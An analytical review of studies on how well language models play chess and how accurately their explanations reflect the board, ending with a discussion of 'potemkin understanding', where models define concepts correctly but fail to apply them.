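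Reasoning models have since improved a great deal. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led its chess leaderboard, far ahead of the Gemini 2.5 generation, and that their written thoughts use familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. The ratings are stronger evidence of skill than the vocabulary, since the chat models of 2024 also talked about strategy but failed to beat an opponent that chose moves at random.

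In November 2026, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was still the highest-rated non-reasoning model on the Lichess-based leaderboard, more than three years after its release. It was also rated far above some recent reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had ratings between 378 and 523 across its four reasoning settings. Even at 523, it should score less than one point in every 500 games against gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

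### Familiar and unfamiliar positions

A model could earn a respectable rating by remembering openings and then relying on general habits. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tried to separate memory from calculation with three sets of 500 positions. Each familiar position had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. For the less familiar ones, a program played ten random moves for each side, and the researchers discarded any position that appeared in the database. For the least familiar, the program placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random, following a few rules that kept the position valid.

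The measure was centipawn loss, which is how much a move worsens the player's position according to Stockfish, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move scored 1,000, the maximum. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 ran at their lowest reasoning settings, and GPT-5 also ran at moderate effort:

| Average centipawn loss (illegal moves) | Familiar | After random moves | Scattered pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
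| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest setting | 14 (0.2%) | 207 (8.2%) | 729 (51.6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest setting | 35 (2.2%) | 434 (17.0%) | 830 (72.0%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | about 72 | 299 |

The figure of 72 follows from the published averages.

The illegal moves are more informative than the quality of play. A bishop moves the same way wherever it stands, so a player who has learned the rules shouldn't break them more often because the position looks strange. Worse play is harder to interpret, because scattered positions may be more difficult to play well and Pleiss and colleagues had no human players for comparison.

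Pleiss and colleagues counted an answer as illegal if it wasn't a properly written move. This accounted for 14.4% of Claude's answers, nearly half of all its illegal moves. The general pattern held when they scored the same answers in a second notation. The models always received the position as a single line of text, so trouble reading unusual lines of text could explain part of the decline.

Reasoning reduced GPT-5's loss by about 40 centipawns per move (77%) in familiar positions and about 550 (65%) in scattered ones, where there was little to remember. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies memory, but that depends on measuring the gains as percentages. It seems more natural to say that reasoning helped a lot everywhere and still left large losses in the scattered positions.

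GPT-5's remaining loss averaged 299, with a standard deviation of 428. That is close to the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1,000 with that average, so most moves must have been either fairly good or disastrous. This spread suggests that the loss was not equivalent to giving away a knight or bishop on every move, although the paper describes it that way.

Song, Wang and Cao (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose another test for memorisation. They transform the board in ways that shouldn't affect who is winning and check whether a model's evaluation stays the same. A model that had only memorised well-known positions could score well on the originals but evaluate the transformed ones differently.

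Famous opening positions are poor for comparing a model's explanations with its play, because the model can recall both the move and the reason for it from the same book.

### Puzzles and human players

Epoch AI's 100 chess puzzles avoid that problem because a program generated all the positions. When the test appeared in December 2025, the best model found the right move in less than 40% of them. By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64%. Epoch AI replaced the test with a second version in October 2026 and reran every model it could. Scores on the two versions are broadly similar but not exactly comparable, partly because the new harness prompts a model to continue, or to answer immediately, when it runs out of tokens.

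The five human players who tried the puzzles scored as follows:

| Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| 2035 | 75% | not reported |
| 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

Their sample was somewhat harder than the full set, and models score an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on it. If GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped by the same amount, it would fall from 64% to about 59%, behind the two best players and ahead of the other three. The human scores are very uncertain because each player attempted only 20 puzzles. A player who got 15 right might have a true success rate from about 53% to 89%.

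GPT-5.6 Sol looks much weaker in whole games than on puzzles. Its best rating on the Lichess-based leaderboard is 1587, a little below Maia-1100, an engine designed to play like a human amateur. The model can spend a very large number of tokens on the single move a puzzle requires. A whole game takes perhaps 40 moves, and one bad move can lose it. A player who avoided a serious blunder on 98% of moves would have less than a 50% chance of getting through 40 moves without one.

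### One model, several ratings

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, is an extreme case of how much the verdict can depend on the test:

| Test | Rating of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|
| A study from Princeton University | 2201 |
| Lichess-based leaderboard, high reasoning | 2178 |
| Lichess-based leaderboard, medium reasoning | 2037 |
| AI Chess Leaderboard (Reasoning), April 2026 | 1869 |
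| ChessBench | 1149 |

The 1869 rating comes from Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. The 1149 rating is the least reliable because it comes secondhand from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Claude wrote. If all five ratings were on the same scale, the model playing at 2201 would score 99.8% against itself playing at 1149. An expert-sounding explanation from Gemini 3.1 Pro would seriously mislead readers about its playing strength if the lower rating is right, but would give a reasonably fair impression if the higher one is.

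Part of the disagreement may come from the two scales having different zero points. The random mover is rated 400 on the Lichess-based leaderboard and −122 in LLM Chess, a difference of 522 points. This offset explains much of the gap between o3's two ratings. Its leaderboard rating of 1334 is 934 points above the random mover, and its LLM Chess rating of 758 is 880 points above. These margins are close partly by luck, because o3's leaderboard rating is uncertain by about 250 points either way.

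*ChessArena*, by Liu, He and colleagues, had 13 language models play over 800 games in four modes, including blindfold chess. The models mostly played one another, so their ratings depend on how good the other models are. None of the models, which included o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, beat Maia-1100.

Reasoning effort can make an even larger difference. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort (51 games), the level of a strong club player, and 623 at medium (34 games), the level of a beginner. Readers therefore can't tell how well it plays from a table that lists only the model's name. High effort costs about $2.19 a game and medium costs $0.26. More effort doesn't always help, though. GPT-5.5 did no better at its highest setting than at its lowest.

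The rule for illegal moves also matters a great deal for a model like GPT-4, whose first attempts on the leaderboard were illegal 13.1% of the time. If each attempt failed independently at that rate and one illegal move lost the game, GPT-4 would get through 40 moves in about 0.4% of games. With one retry per move it would do so in about half, and with two retries in about 91%. These figures are rough because real failures aren't independent. A model that has misplaced a bishop may well misplace it again.

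It matters much less for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which at high effort made a legal move on 99.7% of its first attempts on the leaderboard. Even with no retries, it would forfeit only about 11% of 40-move games, far too few to lower its rating by a thousand points.

The information in the prompt can affect both whether a model makes legal moves and how well it plays. In LLM Chess, o4-mini at low effort scored 73.3% against the random mover under the standard harness, with a draw counting as half a win. It scored 96.7% when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves and making a move was the only available action. Writing the board as a line of text instead of a diagram raised the score to 95.0%. Then removing the list of legal moves lowered it to 86.7%, while Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3% to 36.7%. Each figure is based on 30 games, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

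A low reasoning setting or an awkward way of presenting the board seems a more likely cause of the 1149 rating than a strict forfeit rule alone. A different zero point on the rating scale could also account for several hundred points. ChessBench's own settings would be needed to tell how much of the gap each factor explains.

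## Chess explanations checked against the board

Ratings measure how well a model plays chess, but not how accurately it explains positions. A model that plays at 2201 might still write commentary about pieces that aren't on the board, and a much weaker player might describe positions accurately. Testing this requires checking each claim the model writes against the board.

In *Hallucinations on the Board*, Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues (2026) built ACT-Eval, a method for checking chess explanations against the board. They gave six language models a position, written as a line of text, and a move someone had played in it. Each model had to explain the move as a chess instructor would to an intermediate player. The models didn't have to choose a move, so a bad choice couldn't affect the quality of their explanations.

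### Splitting, checking and matching

GPT-5.4 first splits the commentary into separate claims, and each claim into the smallest parts that a tool can check. Every claim has to include the moves that lead up to it, because "White can capture the bishop" may be true now and false two moves later. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that moving the queen to e4 ("Qe4") centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4, and prepares to invade along the e-file.

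GPT-5.4 then acts as the judge, but it must call at least one chess tool before giving a verdict. It has more than 15 tools, which can look up the piece on a square, list the squares a piece attacks, play out a sequence of moves, or ask Stockfish for an evaluation. For Qe4, one tool confirms that the queen went from b1 to e4, so the first part is true. Another lists the squares the queen attacks from e4, and b4 isn't among them, so the second part is false. The third part is also false, because a pawn on e5 blocks the file. The claim's explanation accuracy is therefore one in three. A stricter score in the paper counts the whole claim as wrong if any part is false.

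Finally, the judge compares the verified claims with ideas from expert commentary on the same move. Coverage is the share of these expert ideas that the model's commentary mentions. The expert commentary comes from Irving Chernev's textbook *Logical Chess: Move by Move* (75 positions) and from notes on the 2026 Candidates Tournament (50 positions). Another 200 test items, which have no expert notes, come from positions where a program that imitates human players predicted a mistake. For these, the models had to explain either the best move or the predicted mistake.

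### Error rates, coverage and bad moves

The models date from spring 2026 or earlier. Without access to tools, they scored as follows:

| Model | Checkable claims that were false | Expert ideas covered | Detection of bad moves (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 58.2% | 22.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 45.3% | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 44.6% | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 30.1% | 23.3 |
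| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | 16.0% | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | 13.9% | 27.6 |

The first two columns rank the models in the same order, so the models that made fewer false claims also mentioned more of what the experts thought important. The open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or proposed illegal moves, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly got the current position right and made mistakes several moves into a variation.

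The last column comes closest to playing ability, because it measures whether the commentary can tell a bad move from a sound one. A move counts as bad if it lowers the player's chance of winning by more than 20 percentage points according to Stockfish. Hebbar and colleagues left out moves that cost between 10 and 20 points, where people often disagree with the engine. If $P$ is the share of criticised moves that really were bad, and $R$ is the share of bad moves that the model criticised, then

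$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

on a scale that the table multiplies by 100. GPT-5.4 criticised 39 of the 265 moves. There were 41 bad moves, and its criticisms hit only 5 of them. Anyone picking 39 moves at random would hit about 6. Claude Opus 4.7 criticised 40 and hit 9. A commentator that criticised every single move would have scored 26.8, better than either of them.

Although 78% of GPT-5.4's checkable claims were true, its commentary was no guide to whether the move was a blunder. Qwen3-32B's error rate was twice as high, but its commentary was a far better guide. It criticised 91 moves, including 27 of the 41 bad ones, whereas criticising 91 moves at random would have caught about 14. It isn't obvious why Qwen3-32B did better, but these models' accuracy about a position didn't predict how well they judged the move.

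Four of the models also wrote commentary with access to the chess tools. With them, GPT-5.4 caught all 41 bad moves, and its error rate fell to 9.2%. As Hebbar and colleagues point out, the improved verdicts mainly show that a model can use an engine's evaluation. A reader of the commentary alone can't tell whether its judgement came from the model or from Stockfish. The tools helped less with finding the important ideas. GPT-5.4's coverage of them stayed at about 44%, though DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 30.1% to 57.2%.

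To check the judge, which was itself a language model, four chess players reviewed 50 of its verdicts. Depending on the player, they agreed with 83–94% of its verdicts that a claim was wrong, but with only 14–57% of its verdicts that a claim was correct. The second range rests on about 15 claims, and it probably understates agreement because the study treated a human verdict of "mostly correct" as "incorrect". Still, the true error rates may well be higher than those in the table.

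The judge also marks some true claims false. One commentary said that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. The judge found that the knight could still get there after several replies by White, but marked the claim false, although this finding supported it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as a second judge, assessed the claim correctly. The two judges disagreed about the exact error rates of three models that had used tools, but they ranked the models in the same order, and GPT-5.4 did not rank itself first.

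### True statements that miss the point

An explanation can be accurate and still miss why a move works. In one test position, Black moves the queen to h4 with check. White's king has to go to g1, since the only other legal reply allows mate. Black's rook then captures a bishop on g2, also with check. That rook had been standing between the two queens, so moving it lets Black's queen attack White's, and White can't save the queen because it has to answer the check.

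One commentary explained all of this. Another called the queen check the strongest move, praised the queen's new square, and described a winning attack with threats such as a further check on h2. It was well written, its claims were defensible, and it judged the move correctly, but it covered none of the expert ideas because it missed the rook capture. A weak player who had been told the move was good could have written much the same thing, as with the safe remarks discussed earlier.

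In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test for the same problem without expert notes. They show a model four positions that follow a good move and four that follow a worse one, and ask it for features, written as short programs, that separate the two groups. They then try each feature on 24 new positions. Eight follow the good move and keep its advantage, eight follow the worse move, and eight follow the good move but lose the advantage through a later mistake. A feature's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

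Most of the models' answers failed on the third group. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, proposed that White's queen is on d1 and Black's is on a5. This was true of the positions it had seen but also true after the advantage had gone, so the answer scored zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, Fable 5 averaged 0.031, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.062, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of eight models, 0.173.

The low scores partly reflect how Press and Golubev prompted the models. In a second procedure, the model proposed general features one at a time, and a program kept those that were more common in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. The program then picked the features that best fitted the move in question. Fable 5 rose from last place to first, scoring 0.296. The model could evidently express useful chess ideas, although the program did much of the choosing. Features with higher scores also made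 a simple position evaluator agree with Stockfish more often, so the score seems to measure something that helps in choosing moves.

Chess vocabulary is much weaker evidence. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, analysed the explanations that GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, gave for 200 endgame puzzles. In pawn endings, the model found the right move 14.0% of the time when it used the terms expected for that kind of ending and 11.1% when it didn't. In rook endings, it found the right move 9.2% of the time with the expected terms and 14.3% without them. For this model, at least, a reader would learn almost nothing from the expected terms about whether a move was right.

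### The model judge that missed the errors

Before ACT-Eval, the closest thing to an automatic grader for chess commentary was GCC-Eval, from *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (Kim, Goh and colleagues, 2024). It uses a language model to score commentary from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency, but not for correctness. The model also receives a chess engine's analysis when it scores relevance and completeness.

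Hebbar and colleagues show a commentary that GCC-Eval scored 4.9 out of 5, although two of the commentary's three main claims were false. It also got a near-perfect mark for completeness, which is supposed to depend on covering the critical points on the board, yet it covered none of the experts' key ideas. The high score is easier to excuse for the false claims, because a false claim can be perfectly relevant to a move.

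This wasn't a freak result. Hebbar and colleagues scored 500 commentaries by both methods, and ACT-Eval found that in 264 of them at least half of the checkable claims were false. GCC-Eval gave 39.8% of those 264 a relevance mark of 4 or more, and gave 25.0% of them a completeness mark that high. (Turning this into a likelihood ratio would also require the same percentages for the other 236.)

The design of the judge seems to matter more than which model runs it. Hebbar and colleagues took 29 false claims that all four human checkers had rejected with high confidence. GPT-5.4 missed 48% of them when it relied on its own knowledge of chess, and 21% when it could use the tools.

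Kim and colleagues had also asked five fairly strong players to rate commentary from 2024. The players rated GPT-4o's comments as more fluent but less correct than comments people had posted on a chess site. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o's comments scored 0.84 for fluency and 0.36 for correctness, while the human comments scored 0.62 for both.

### QUEEN, a strong player with weaker explanations

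None of these studies measured how well the models played whole games. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) measured both play and explanation for five models, including one they had built, in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. This is the Princeton study that rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201.

Their own model, QUEEN, has about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the flagship models from the other models' developers. It joins two existing networks. One is a network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that plays at close to superhuman strength without searching ahead but produces no words. The other is SmolLM3-3B, a small language model with little or no chess training. New layers between them give the language model access to the engine network's internal representation of the position each time it writes a token.

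At first, the language model can't interpret what it receives. Bhaskar and colleagues froze both networks and trained the connecting layers (and some new tokens for squares and pieces) on questions whose answers a program could check. The first questions were about which piece stands on a square, the next were about which moves are legal, and the last covered the same things after up to eight further moves. After this training, the system correctly answered 99.97% of questions about the current placement of the pieces and 96.07% of those about moves and attacks in future positions. This ability is close to what Marcello called board vision, and here the developers trained for it directly.

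They then taught the system to write explanations by fine-tuning it on about 8,400 examples from GPT-5.6 Sol, after removing those that recommended a bad or illegal move. This first version had a rating of 1782.

The rest of the training is a loop in which the current version of the model analyses a position and names three promising moves. It then analyses the position after each move as though it were new. If one of those analyses recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position, so that training concentrates on positions slightly too hard for the model. Otherwise, another language model merges the three analyses into one explanation of the original position. Stockfish compares the main lines of the new and old explanations at the first move where they differ, and the process discards the new explanation if its move is worse. The next version trains on the remaining explanations.

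The rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, with one dip. The median grandmaster has a Lichess blitz rating of 2730.

Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the first version with parts removed. When they replaced the engine network with a written list of where every piece stands, the rating fell from 1782 to 514, and the share of tactical puzzles in which its first move wasn't a mistake fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. When they kept the engine network but skipped the question-and-answer training, the rating was again 514, and the puzzle share was 1.3%.

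The puzzle figures are more reliable than the 514 rating, which is the floor for a model that loses every game. All three versions learned from explanations by the same teacher, so good examples of chess prose weren't enough to produce good play. The examples didn't need to be fluent either. Another variant started from stiff template sentences generated by a program from Stockfish's analysis, and its first version was rated 2115, higher than the one that had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol.

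QUEEN's explanations are not as good as its moves. In a sample analysis, it recommends a sensible queen move and also describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but no knight starts on f8. The problem extends to the lines that it gives in support of its moves. In 1,000 ordinary positions, its recommended move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time, but the full line avoided one only 66.6% of the time. So in nearly a third of the cases where the advice was good, the line offered to justify it contained a mistake. The proportion was similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 29%. (A mistake several moves into a line doesn't always undermine the case for the first move.)

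C1-4B, a model of similar size from the University of Toronto, shows the opposite pattern. In *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation*, Tang, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash puzzles with Stockfish's solutions and told it to write as though it were working out the answers itself. They trained C1-4B on this prose, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct moves. C1-4B solved 48.1% of 900 puzzles, compared with 40.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, and its explanations averaged only 178 tokens.

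The model in the QUEEN study scored 4.94 out of 5 for the fluency of its prose, but it lost all 32 of its games, and its recommended move was a mistake in 61% of ordinary positions. Tang and colleagues had trained it only on puzzles, and they acknowledge that positions with several reasonable moves are a different problem.

### What five models can tell us

Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score each model's explanations from 1 to 5 on fluency, conceptual coherence and structural coherence. Fluency covers whether the writing is clear and grammatical and whether it gives reasons for its moves. Conceptual coherence means making no false statements about patterns and themes, such as calling a move a fork when it attacks only one piece. Structural coherence means that the lines discussed contain no bad or illegal moves.

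| Model | Rating | Fluency | Conceptual coherence | Structural coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 4.45 | 2.76 | 3.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 4.98 | 3.30 | 3.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 4.99 | 3.61 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 4.96 | 2.94 | 2.82 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 4.94 | 2.16 | 2.48 |

The correlation coefficient $r$ measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) to +1. With $x$ for a model's rating and $y$ for its fluency,

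$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. The average rating is 1861 and the average fluency is 4.864. QUEEN is 836 points above the first average and 0.414 below the second, so it contributes −346 to the top of the fraction. C1-4B contributes −102, and the other three together contribute +62. The total of −386, divided by about 760, gives −0.51. Taken at face value, the more fluent models played worse.

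That would be a rash conclusion. Without QUEEN, the correlation is about +0.90, which looks like strong evidence for the opposite view and isn't, because the other four fluency scores span only 0.05 points. A slightly different sample of explanations could put them in any order. The same exercise with the other two scores, leaving out one model at a time, gives this:

| Correlation with rating | All five models | Without QUEEN | Without C1-4B |
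|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −0.51 | +0.90 | −0.89 |
| Conceptual coherence | +0.64 | +0.94 | −0.42 |
| Structural coherence | +0.88 | +0.88 | +0.67 |

The link between conceptual coherence and playing strength depends entirely on C1-4B, whose estimated rating of 514 is the least certain number in the study. Its weakest opponent was rated 1978. Ignoring draws, even a player rated 1500 would more likely than not lose all 32 games, so the results can't distinguish a rating of 514 from one of 1500. If C1-4B's true rating were 1500, the correlation for conceptual coherence would fall from 0.64 to 0.39.

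Only structural coherence is consistently related to playing strength, partly because of how it is scored. The judge looks for bad moves in the text, using Stockfish's evaluations, so a model that recommends good moves will tend both to score well and to win games. The score is still useful because it suggests that the moves in an explanation are a better guide to playing strength than the prose around them, and a reader with an engine can check the moves.

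GPT-5.6 Sol, which served as the judge, was also one of the models evaluated, and it gave its own explanations the highest marks for both fluency and conceptual coherence. It may have deserved them, but the study had no second judge to check its marks, and a chess engine helps a model judge least with conceptual claims.

The table does show large gaps between how fluently a model explains chess and how well it plays. C1-4B and GPT-5.6 Sol are 0.05 points apart in fluency, yet C1-4B lost every game and GPT-5.6 Sol plays at a rating of 2071. QUEEN resembles Polanyi's cyclist, who can ride a bicycle but can't explain how he keeps his balance. It would be expected to score about 99% against Luna, but its explanations got a lower mark than Luna's for conceptual coherence.

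### Does the explanation help its reader play?

A more practical way to test an explanation is to give it to a player and see whether they choose better moves. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, tested explanations this way on both models and people. A language model wrote a short description of how to play a puzzle, and a reader then played the puzzle. At each turn, the test tried up to three opponent replies and continued with the one the reader handled worst. The reader's score was the chance of winning from the final position, estimated from Stockfish's evaluation.

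Thirty university students tried 30 puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. They averaged 0.437 without help, 0.513 with a description by o3, and 0.531 with the book's solution. Perfect play would have scored 0.722. When the opponent made only the engine's preferred replies, o3's descriptions did slightly better than the book's, at 0.604 against 0.573. Both kinds of description helped, and the differences between them were small compared with the variation among students.

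The explanations could help even when they were partly wrong. One told students to take a pawn on d5 with the queen. The piece was a knight, but taking it was the right move.

It would be easy to conclude that o3 must understand these puzzles, since its explanations improved people's play. But o3 hadn't solved them. Cui and colleagues had given it the engine's best moves and asked it to put them into words. In a separate experiment with 100 other puzzles, they also had models write descriptions from nothing more than the position and a few accurate keywords, such as "fork", so that the writer had to find the moves itself. The readers were o3 and a weaker player, gpt-oss-120b:

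| Description | Score when o3 reads it | Score when gpt-oss-120b reads it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| By o3, from keywords | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| By gpt-oss-120b, from keywords | 0.519 | 0.253 |
| By o3, from the engine's moves | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| By gpt-oss-120b, from the engine's moves | 0.795 | 0.619 |

It hardly mattered which writer produced the description when they had the engine's moves, but when they had only keywords, the better player's description was more useful to both readers. With just two writers, this is suggestive at most, but it fits the idea that an explanation's usefulness reflects the writer's skill only when the writer has to supply the moves. Even o3 could make serious mistakes without the engine. In one puzzle, both writers recommended a capture with Black's queen when the only legal capture was with the king.

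Poor explanations can also make a model perform worse. The keyword description by gpt-oss-120b lowered o3's score from 0.622 to 0.519. Parfenova found a similar effect with Qwen2.5-32B, which ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of positions when it saw only the board, but in 26% when it was also shown a brief explanation from a different puzzle.

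## Experiments that ask a model to explain and then to act

Most of the chess studies tested explanations and moves separately, so they provide little evidence about whether a model acts on an explanation it has just given. Outside chess, researchers have tested this more directly by asking a model to explain a concept or rule, checking the explanation, and then giving the same model a task that requires using that concept or rule.

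### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) opens with an example from GPT-4o. The model explained an ABAB rhyme scheme clearly and correctly, but then used words that didn't rhyme when writing text meant to follow that scheme. When the researchers asked about the result, it seemed to recognise the fault. They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

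An exam covers a tiny fraction of the questions one could ask about a subject, yet we usually accept a good mark as proof that a person understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues think this is reasonable because people misunderstand things in only a few structured ways. Somebody who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

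To make this exact, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is $f^*$, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that a person might hold. A *keystone* is a smallest possible set of questions $S$ for which

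$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

A person who gets everything in the keystone set $S$ right must have the concept right. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets everything in $S$ right but its interpretation of the concept, $f$, still differs from the correct one, $f^*$.

Suppose the only mistake people ever made about haiku was to think the syllable pattern is 5-8-5. Then "How many syllables are in the second line?" would be a keystone by itself, because anyone who answered it correctly would understand haiku. A model could answer "seven" and still accept limericks as haiku, because it may make mistakes that people don't. Whether a question is a keystone depends on which mistakes people actually make, and that can't be determined mathematically.

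For their main test, Mancoridis and colleagues used correct definitions as the keystone. They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They graded the definitions themselves and accepted 211 of 224 (94.2%). Each model then had to classify examples as genuine or not, generate new examples under constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

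The *potemkin rate* is how often a model fails at such a task after defining the concept correctly, scaled so that chance performance counts as 1. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing, then

$$\text{potemkin rate} = \frac{1-a}{1-c}$$

In classification, the models were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the rate is 0.275/0.5 = 0.55. Guessing would not produce a valid game or sonnet, so for generating and editing $c$ is zero and the rate is the share of failures, which was 0.40 for both.

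These three numbers are easy to misread. Classification has the highest potemkin rate but the lowest share of wrong answers, at 27.5% against 40% for the other two. (Halving all three rates to get back to plain errors is also a mistake, since only the first was doubled.) Averaging the seven models' published results and turning them all into plain error rates gives a clearer picture:

| Wrong answers after a correct definition | Classify | Generate | Edit |
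|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

Game theory was the models' best subject for classifying and by far their worst for generating, while the reverse was true of psychological biases. If a model either grasped a concept or merely recited its definition, we would expect its results on the three tasks to rise and fall together, so the form of the task seems to matter at least as much as the concept.

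### Models that disagree with themselves

A model might fail at these tasks because it has a slightly wrong idea of a concept and applies it consistently, or because it has no stable idea at all. To distinguish these causes, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five genuine and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they showed each example to the model that had written it and asked whether it was genuine.

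This test follows earlier work by West and colleagues, who argued in "The Generative AI Paradox" (2023) that generative models can produce expert-looking work without understanding it as well as a person capable of producing it would. They tested GPT-4-generation models, so the paper is now mostly of historical interest, but the idea of comparing what a model makes with what it can recognise has lasted.

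The models contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average; the incoherence score is twice that rate, or 0.22. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 30%. In game theory, Claude disagreed with itself on 52% of its own examples, slightly above the 50% expected by chance. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 contradicted themselves only about 2% of the time.

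Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that the failures come partly from incoherence, but a comparison between models doesn't support this very well. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were far more inconsistent than the other models, yet made slightly fewer classification errors than the average of the seven models. Gemini 2.0 Flash was wrong on all nine of the games it had to construct under constraints, but was inconsistent on only 8% of its game theory examples.

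A second automatic test started from questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. When a model got one right, it wrote five related questions, answered them, and later graded its answers, along with versions to which it had deliberately added a subtle error. A grade counted as wrong if the model rejected its original answer or accepted an altered one. This happened 31% of the time, and the reported rate is double that, 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model approves its own mistake.

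In the published example, one person's father's grandfather and another's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people are third cousins, but then graded its own answer as wrong. This is a grading failure, and it would be odd to describe it as a model explaining something that it couldn't do. The test also penalizes a model that is bad at inventing subtle errors. O3-mini, which was almost perfectly consistent about its own examples, graded 33% of these answers wrongly, so the two tests evidently measure different things.

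### Objections to the potemkin results

Doubling the classification errors is a reasonable way to correct for guessing, though critics have complained that it inflates them. If a student knows the answers to some yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, half the guesses will be right by luck, so a student with 27.5% wrong was guessing on 55%. But this assumes that every error is a failed guess. For the psychological biases, an error means that the model disagreed with the majority of three psychologists about a post on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In one post, a young man worries that his girlfriend is secretive about her phone. A sensible reader could disagree with the majority about whether he shows "naive cynicism" without guessing.

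The missing human comparison is more serious. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the tasks to people. They used their own judgement to decide which mistakes a person who understands the concept wouldn't make. They are probably right about those mistakes, but their theory requires that people who can *define* the concept wouldn't make them either. Plenty of students memorise definitions for an exam and can't use them, much like Ryle's chess player with his maxims. If people with correct definitions got 20% of the classifications wrong, the models' 27.5% would be unremarkable, and a correct definition wouldn't show that anyone, human or model, understood the concept.

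Mancoridis and colleagues partly addressed this by making the keystone harder. They required a correct definition and several correct classifications, then checked whether the model could answer ten more questions about the concept correctly. The extra requirements helped only modestly, but getting all ten right is a demanding standard. A model with 90% accuracy on each question would do so about 35% of the time if its errors were independent, and one with 72.5% accuracy about 4% of the time.

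Some of the tasks were also hard in themselves. The game theory prompts could ask for a three-by-three game with exactly four Pareto optimal outcomes (ones where nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse) and no repeated numbers, and a program graded the results. A person who understood Pareto optimality perfectly might need several attempts. The bias prompts asked for a passage showing two named biases and avoiding a third, and language models are good at that kind of task. This difference in difficulty would explain why the subjects changed places in the table. It explains the classification errors less easily, because there the model only had to recognise an example.

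Even if all these objections succeed, a reader who trusted GPT-4o to classify examples because it had defined the concept correctly would have been let down about a quarter of the time. We can't tell whether a correct definition predicts better classification, because the whole study had only 13 incorrect definitions, too few for a useful comparison.

The age of the models also limits the results. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model in the main test, shares its base model with DeepSeek-V3, so comparing the two is a rough test of what reasoning adds. R1 got 9% of the game theory classifications wrong, compared with about 23% for V3. It did worse than V3 on the psychological biases (41% against 35%) and at editing (52% against 36%). Reasoning seems to have helped most on tasks that required calculation.

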